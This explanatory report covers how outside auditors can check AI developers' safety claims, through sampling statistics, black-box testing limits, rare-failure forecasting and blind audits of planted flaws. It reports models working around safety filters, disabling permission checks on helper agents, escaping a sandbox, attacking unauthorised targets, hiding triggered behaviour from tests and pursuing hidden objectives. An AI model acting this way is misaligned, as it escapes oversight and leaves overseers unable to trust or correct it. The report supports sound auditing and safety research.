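# How outside auditors with limited resources can verify a developer's safety claims about an AI model

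## What does a developer claim, and what does an auditor need to check it?

In an AI safety audit, outsiders examine an AI model and the company that developed it. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text themselves. Increasingly, they also act as agents that write code, browse the web and send messages. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models and keep the weights secret.

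The developer is the company that builds a model and makes claims about its safety. The auditor is the outside party that checks those claims, with less access and fewer resources. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on what it tested and what it concluded. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are overall. Customers, insurers and regulators rely on these documents but mostly cannot check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do grant more access, they tend to do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

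### Five kinds of claim

What an auditor needs depends on what the developer has claimed. The most common claim in a system card is how often the model misbehaves on a specified kind of input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters, and very rarely launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring caught such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. This figure describes Anthropic's internal use of the model and leaves out whatever the monitors missed.

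A model's measured failure rate depends on the mix of inputs used to test it. The audit distribution is the mix used in testing, the deployment distribution is the mix the model receives in real use, and a figure from one may not hold for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to divert an agent from its user's request. Astra resisted OpenAI's own automated attacks 99.79 percent of the time. On 1,810 attacks from the security-testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is for a single attempt and the second is for 15. If attempts are independent, a failure rate of 0.21 percent per attempt gives a chance of 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1 percent, that at least one of 15 succeeds.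 The rest of the gap must come from differences in the attacks and the set-up. Both figures can be correct, but neither is the rate an ordinary user would experience.

A universal claim is that a model never does something, on any input. Developers seldom write "never". They report that they found no instances of a behavior, which a hurried reader will take to mean that the model never does it. Anthropic, for instance, reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or of overtly malicious actions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model went beyond its authorized target "in 0% of cases".

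That zero comes from a test described in the system card. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and planted a second target in the infrastructure surrounding each exercise, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", since the test covers two planted services during unusually difficult exercises. The company expanded this warning six days after it first published the card. The announcement does not include the caveat beside the number.

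Other claims place a capability or an effect below a threshold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model would do the work of the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Sol below its High level for AI self-improvement and the sister model GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

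To check a threshold claim, an auditor needs to know where the threshold lies in measurable terms and have some reason to think the test drew out the model's full ability. Auditors often lack both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next version, accepts Anthropic's decision that the newer model also stays below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside can tell what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold. On a test of simulated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked saturated and its targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but an outsider would need the test materials to judge.

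In a claim of identity, the developer states that the model it tested is the model people use, which connects the evidence to the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for the newest pair, states that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable is the public version, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, goes to vetted organizations. Safety conclusions can depend heavily on this claim. For an earlier pair, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour (such as deception or cooperation with misuse) in Mythos 5 and inferred that the level in Fable 5 "will be similar" because the underlying model was the same.

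That inference covers the weights, but users interact with a larger system. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that in most Claude applications the safeguards send flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Some answers that Fable users receive therefore come from a different model.

The remaining kind of claim is about process: which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and how. For example, OpenAI states that it built one of its alignment tests, on whether the model respects a refusal from an automated reviewer, after Astra had finished training, and that it did not use the test in training. If that were false, a good score might show only that the model had practised. An auditor cannot check this by talking to the model. Process claims can also be honest mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing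 the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. And on what looks like the same planted-prize test, OpenAI reports 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement and 55.4 percent in its system card. Different settings for reasoning effort may explain the gap, but an outsider cannot tell from the two numbers.

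Developers also use some of these claims to support others. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the company's case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. One of them, "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", is a threshold claim about an effect. Another, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four sub-claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training processes actually used, and the alignment assessment. An auditor who confirmed a rate in that assessment would have checked one piece of evidence for one of these four sub-claims.

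### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, as any paying customer can. This is enough to measure how often the model shows a behavior on inputs the auditor chooses, and to refute a claim that the model never shows it by finding one output that does.

An auditor's findings can depend heavily on which version of the model it tests. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks, tested several variants of an OpenAI model before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One variant had OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set planned for the public release. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models had refused in the same condition.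 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along, so a tester with access only to the public product would have missed the gap in the model's own refusals.

White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. This gives an auditor some evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Such evidence is useful for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. But an auditor cannot read from the weights which tests the developer ran or which results it left out.

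To check those claims, an auditor needs access to training records, documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with employees. An embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, gets the most of this access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats with Anthropic's models. The public learned of the failure from Anthropic's risk report in August. Only internal access of this kind could have exposed it early, because querying the public product would not have revealed it.

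### What an auditor runs short of

Even with good access, auditors have limited supplies of four things: queries, computing power, expert time and confidential information.

Queries cost money, and finding rare behaviour takes many of them. An auditor would need 10,000 queries, on average, to see something that happens once in 10,000 completions. When each test is a long task for an agent, computing power becomes the limit. To compare Astra with its predecessor, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An auditor repeating that would have to pay for the runs and would also need access to the tasks.

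Expert time is short, partly because schedules are tight. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Some tests also need people with unusual skills. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a biology exercise with two scenarios and sixteen participants in each. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Few auditors could recruit such a group on short notice, let alone graders able to judge the results.

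Developers limit access to confidential information, partly for good reasons. In a 2026 risk report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted text that might help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive details. For a pilot report the year before, Anthropic had shown all the redacted text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, in part because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot query them.

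An auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. For example, a complete test log from the developer can save thousands of queries, if the auditor can confirm that the log is complete.

### Provers and verifiers

Computer scientists have a theory of how a weak party can check the claims of a strong party it does not trust. The strong party is called the prover and the weak party the verifier. In an audit, the developer is usually the prover and the auditor the verifier.

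Suppose Ana is colour-blind and holds two pens that look identical to her. Ben tells her that one is red and the other green. Ana puts the pens behind her back and flips a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them to Ben and asks whether she swapped them. If the pens differ in colour, Ben answers correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he is right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and his chance of doing so twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. So if Ben is right every time, Ana can become confident that the pens differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

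Her check is complete, meaning that a true claim, honestly defended, passes with high probability (here, with certainty). It is also sound, meaning that a false claim fails with high probability, whatever the prover does. An auditor needs both properties, because a test that passes every model is perfectly complete and one that fails every model is perfectly sound, yet neither can distinguish true claims from false ones.

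Soundness is the fragile property, because Ana's check depends on Ben not seeing the coin. If there were a mirror behind her, he could answer every question correctly even if the two pens were identical. An honest Ben would do exactly as well as before, so she couldn't detect the problem from the results. A developer gains the same advantage by learning the auditor's test questions in advance.

The theory is useful to auditors because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Someone who factors 8,633 by trying the primes in order needs twenty-four divisions to find the first factor, 89, but someone who is given the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The prover does the search and hands over the result, which the verifier can check without trusting the prover.

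Some findings about AI models are hard to produce but easy to check. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but anyone can then replay that prompt with almost no effort. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. If Anthropic had claimed that the model never leaves its sandbox, the record of this incident would have been enough to refute the claim.

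Most safety claims are hard to audit because the developer is claiming that a failure is absent. A developer that has found a failure can show it, but one that has found none has no single piece of evidence that would prove its claim. It can share its transcripts, which take an auditor less work to read than to produce. But the auditor can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the developer shared all of them.

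### Verifying a claim and making a fresh evaluation

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which an outside party, with "deep, secure access to non-public information", rigorously verifies a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. To verify is to confirm whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. To evaluate is to measure or characterize a model, a system or the organization that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

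Verifying a claim can be very different from evaluating a model afresh, as OpenAI's report of zero attacks in the planted-prize test shows. To verify that result, an auditor would obtain the logs, confirm which version of Astra ran and at what settings, and count the attacks. To evaluate the same tendency afresh, the auditor would build a new trap in a different setting, perhaps an office network instead of a hacking exercise. Even a completely successful verification could establish only what happened with the two planted services, while a new evaluation might find something the developer had not looked for, as SecureBio's did.

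But a fresh evaluation uses more of nearly every scarce resource, and its result can be hard to interpret. If the auditor's trap catches Astra in 3 percent of runs, OpenAI's reported rate of zero may still be true, since the two tests draw on different distributions. Verification avoids this problem by keeping to the developer's own test. It also takes fewer resources when the developer has already done the most demanding work and will open its records. An auditor with only black-box access lacks the logs needed for verification, so it has to run its own tests and infer what it can from the model's answers.

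## How much can an auditor learn by querying the model alone?

An auditor with black-box access can query a model as many times as its budget allows and count the failures. Often it will find none. If the model correctly handles all n inputs drawn at random from the audit distribution, its true failure rate on that distribution, p, may still be above zero, and the auditor wants to know how high it could be.

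### The rule of three

If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn) for small p. The auditor rules out every value of p that would make passing all n tests less than 5 percent likely. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

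Supporting a claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and "at most 1 in a million" takes about 3 million. For 99 percent confidence, the numbers rise to about 4,600 and 4.6 million. A single failure among n tests raises the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 4,700 tests to support "at most 1 in 1,000".

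| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A billion queries a day is a realistic volume, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the use of language models at billions a day. At one billion, a model that fails once in a million queries fails about 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for rude replies but not for usable help with a weapon. To show that the model fails at most once a day, an auditor would need 3 billion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as the model receives in three days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that behaviour developers never saw while building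 a model can become prominent once the public uses it.

The cost depends on the test. At one cent per query, 3 million short questions would cost $30,000, which a well-funded auditor could pay. If each test is a long agent task that costs $10, 3 million of them would cost $30 million.

The rule also rests on assumptions that an audit can easily violate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adapts a checklist from traditional software testing that includes the mix of uses, the dependence between tests and the quality of the judge.

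Whether tests are independent matters because failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took templates for school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one template, about 82 percent of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred in versions containing the fraction 2/7. This clustering isn't a problem if the auditor samples at random from all the versions. But 3,000 tests that reword the same 50 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, and 50 tests without a failure only support an upper limit of about 6 percent on the failure rate.

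If the judge, meaning the person or model grading the answers, misses half of all failures, a clean run of n tests supports only an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will report about three failures in 3,000 tests of a perfect model.

### Measuring a rate

Some failures are common enough to measure directly, such as a model giving way when a user insists on a wrong answer. The standard error, or typical random error, of a failure rate p measured over n tests is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. To get within one percentage point, the auditor needs n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.01² tests. That is about 3,460 tests at a rate of 10 percent, and it peaks at 9,604 at a rate of 50 percent.

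An auditor who wants a guarantee that doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the chance of an average over n tests missing its true value by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With t = 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of error, the auditor needs 18,445 tests. Under either method, halving the margin of error quadruples the number of tests needed.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more tests than showing that the rate is below a given limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 10 million samples to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The more precise measurement can still be useful. On one template, two models that both exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy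 had estimated failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent, so one failed more than twice as often as the other.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With randomness switched off and one answer taken per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. An auditor who relies on the single-answer test therefore learns little about what a persistent user could get.

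### Sampling from something like real use

The rule of three applies only to the audit distribution, and the developer holds most of the inputs that resemble real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well such inputs work in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team graded real traffic the same way and compared the results.

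Most of the forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been perfectly faithful. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by half or more.

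An outside auditor has no access to last month's ChatGPT conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens ten times in a million replies from one that happens a thousand times, but not to detect a twofold difference reliably. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 64 percent of the time. The method may be less accurate for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may represent their users less well.

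Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to grade for. With about 700,000 samples of real traffic, the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000. They claim only 1 in 35,000, because they assume that reviewers will notice a new kind of misbehaviour only after it has appeared ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. This seems a fairer standard for an open-ended search than the rule of three, which holds only if the auditor recognizes the first failure it sees. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

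### When the test inputs miss the danger

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how wrong an auditor can be when testing and real use differ. The analysis concerns a model that behaves unsafely only on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger can be as ordinary as snow. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was hardly tested in snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them would also fit, with the signs of real use as its trigger.

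The bounds use five symbols:

- m is the number of queries the auditor makes.
- ε is the probability that an input from the audit distribution is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input from the deployment distribution is a trigger, which may be much larger than ε.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs, where loss is a score for harm from 0 to 1.
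- η is the chance of missing every trigger that the auditor is willing to accept.

The auditor wants to estimate the deployment risk, the model's average loss over the deployment distribution. A passive auditor draws m inputs at random from the audit distribution. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the risk from the model's answers, there is a model for which the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

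The proof compares a model that is safe everywhere with one that gives exactly the same answers except on triggers. A fair coin decides which one the auditor receives. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the auditor's inputs is a trigger, in which case both models would give the same answers and the auditor can only guess which one it has. The models' deployment risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between those risks is off by at least δL/2. The auditor's estimate falls on the wrong side with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m. Multiplying these two quantities gives the bound on average over the coin flip, so the bound must hold for at least one of the two models.

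With ε = 0.00001, m = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the expected number of triggers in the whole audit is 0.1, and the chance that the auditor encounters none is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. The bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, so even the best method has an expected error of at least about 2.3 percentage points on one of the two models.

If the safe model never fails, the unsafe model will also show no failures in nine audits out of ten, and the rule of three will then put its failure rate below 0.03 percent. This bound is correct for the audit distribution, where the true rate is 0.001 percent, but in deployment the unsafe model fails on 10 percent of queries.

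The auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to have at least a 1 − η chance of meeting a trigger. With η = 0.05, the numerator is about 3, which is the rule of three again. In the example, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries, thirty times its budget. If it could draw its inputs from the deployment distribution, where one in ten is a trigger, it would need only about 30.

#### How much the bounds establish

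Real auditors usually follow up suspicious answers with new questions rather than sampling blindly. Srivastava proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) for this kind of adaptive auditor. In the proof, a random rule determines which of all possible inputs are triggers, so each new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, no matter how the auditor chooses it. The chance that at least one of m queries hits a trigger is therefore at most mε.

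This bound is much weaker. In the example it is 0.0000025 × 0.9, or about 0.000002, which is 10,000 times smaller than the passive bound. Triggers scattered at random are on average no more common in deployment than in testing, so δ drops out of the formula. An auditor who reported the safe model's risk would be off by only 0.00001 on average. The adaptive bound therefore leaves open whether a resourceful auditor could find a flaw that affects 10 percent of real use, as someone testing the car might by thinking to try it in snow.

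A separate theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can hide unsafe behaviour from any black-box auditor with realistic computing power.

All of these results concern worst-case models. Srivastava constructs models whose outputs reveal hidden behavior only on trigger inputs, and states that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models are like this. The bounds do rule out a guarantee that black-box testing will work for every model. An auditor who reports a low deployment risk after a black-box audit finds no problems must therefore be relying on an assumption beyond the test results, perhaps that the test inputs resemble real use or that this model has no such hidden behavior.

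Srivastava also gives a more hopeful result for an auditor with white-box access, who has a probe that inspects the model's internals and flags triggers. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₀ is the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes and α₁ is the share of triggers it correctly flags. To estimate the deployment risk to within r, with at most probability η of a larger error, the theorem requires (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples from the deployment distribution and the same number from the audit distribution. The number of samples no longer depends on ε, the rarity of triggers in testing.

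This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The auditor needs samples from deployment and a good probe, with known error rates, for a kind of trigger it may never have seen. Suppose the probe is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input, so γ = 0.8, and the auditor wants to be within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The formula then requires about 1.5 million samples of each kind. A black-box auditor who had the deployment inputs could do without the probe by running the model on them and averaging the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 inputs would be enough.

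One step of the proof also drops the denominators of two averages, an algebra error that generally biases the loss estimates. For example, if α₀ is 0.95, α₁ is 0.85 and every input has a loss of 0.4, the formula for the loss on triggers gives 0.45 instead of 0.4. The theorem is therefore weak support for the idea that a model's internals can reveal what its outputs don't, though the idea may well be right.

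### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Srivastava's unsafe model shows no warning signs before it meets a trigger, but many real models do. Several groups have tried to use near misses on ordinary inputs to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that the space of possible inputs is so large that a search for bad ones may never be thorough enough to give confidence, whereas estimating their probability might not require finding any.

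The best-known forecast comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by people at Anthropic. The paper starts from the observation that a prompt which fails to break a model usually has some small chance of succeeding on another attempt, called its elicitation probability. An ordinary test counts two refused prompts as passes even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion.

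The method is based on how quickly this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion. The next two steps give exponents of about 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 breaks the model at least once in about 460 attempts, and one in 100,000 at least once in about 60. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

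They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecast was too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time.

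An outside auditor may struggle to match even that. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the elicitation probability from the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed piece of text. An auditor who sees only finished answers has to estimate it by submitting the same prompt many times. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers. Throughout the study, they also assumed that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

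In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. The bad outcome was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their analysis splits the forecast error into parts. Random noise usually pushes the forecast up. If the scores of the most dangerous prompts do not follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most relevant error here arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, which pushes the forecast down. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line described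 only ordinary prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This is a milder form of Srivastava's problem, and Schwarzer and Niekum similarly conclude that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. But only someone who can retrain the model can use this method. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

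#### Making rare failures common

An auditor can also focus on prompts likely to cause failures, then correct for how rare those prompts are in real use. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 real queries. The auditor tests 1,000 prompts of that kind and sees 50 failures, a rate of 5 percent. That kind of prompt therefore adds 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million, to the overall failure rate. Random sampling would need 200,000 queries, on average, to find one such failure. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. They draw samples from a distribution in which failures are common, and weight each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

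Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often three very small language models would produce particular word fragments. They chose fragments with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running more than 4 billion random inputs. Each method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of the fragments even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates, did worse but still beat random sampling. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one reason the leading version of that approach can go wrong is that it treats two components of the model's activations as independent when they may only be uncorrelated.

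Both approaches need access to the model's internals, as do several of their successors. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, sample harmful answers from that version, and reweight them. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but use its internal signals to decide which half-written answers to continue.

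Two methods work with black-box access. In the first, Kim and colleagues learn which values in a problem template tend to cause mistakes and focus the tests on those values. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this took 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction depends on having a template with a known set of variations and answers that a computer can check, and few safety questions come in that form.

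In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They find the prompts that produce, say, the longest tenth of replies, explore similar prompts to find the longest tenth of those, and continue. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave extremely long replies. But they generate the prompts from another language model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate rates in deployment. An auditor could use these probabilities to compare two models under the same conditions.

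The corrections in all these methods account only for failures that the search can find. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post, uses a second model to help estimate harmful behaviour in the small model Qwen 3 4B. A commenter on the post gives an example in which the second model's most common insult is "numbskull", while the model under test is more likely to say "buffoon". As the auditor mixes in more of the second model, "numbskull" becomes more common and "buffoon" does not. An auditor who extrapolates back from the mixture will then miss "buffoon", the insult that users are most likely to receive.

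## How often do auditors find a flaw that was planted?

Srivastava's bounds apply to the worst model an auditor could meet. To find out how auditors do on less extreme models, researchers run blind tests in which they plant a flaw in a model, hide it from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it. Some also include models without a planted flaw, to count how often the auditors report a flaw that isn't there.

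### Small models and queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test in November on models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They trained eight small models on records from a large clinical trial, using four methods that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

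Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age. The rest had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69. The group and step flaws shifted the log-odds, the scale on which these models add up risk, by 1. This changes a predicted risk of 50 percent to 27 or 73 percent.

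The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and get the model's prediction for any patient it invented, but it could not see inside the model. Astra audited each model three times, and a program scored its reports by rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent, and a typical run took 16 minutes. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as 24 independent tests rather than 72, and the 95 percent interval is wide, from 80 to 99 percent. All three misses were on one model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a weak risk factor.

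That is a high rate, but the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The researchers, who knew the same three kinds, wrote a script that found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their test doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what kind of flaw to look for, which is how auditors usually have to work.

Astra also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, typically a tiny step in a type of model whose predictions always move in steps. Another 164 reports, or 15 percent of those checked, matched nothing the researchers could find in the model. When Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs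 the first problem listed didn't exist in the model.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

Auditors can scan a stroke model fairly thoroughly because it takes 25 inputs and returns one number, but a language model accepts any text, so they can't scan it as thoroughly. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which involved gaming the scores used in its training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had different levels of access, but one model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from a team's skill or luck. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it produced no false-alarm rate.

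Human teams are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know which flaw was planted, so researchers have built automated auditors. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of parallel conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested an agent at a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

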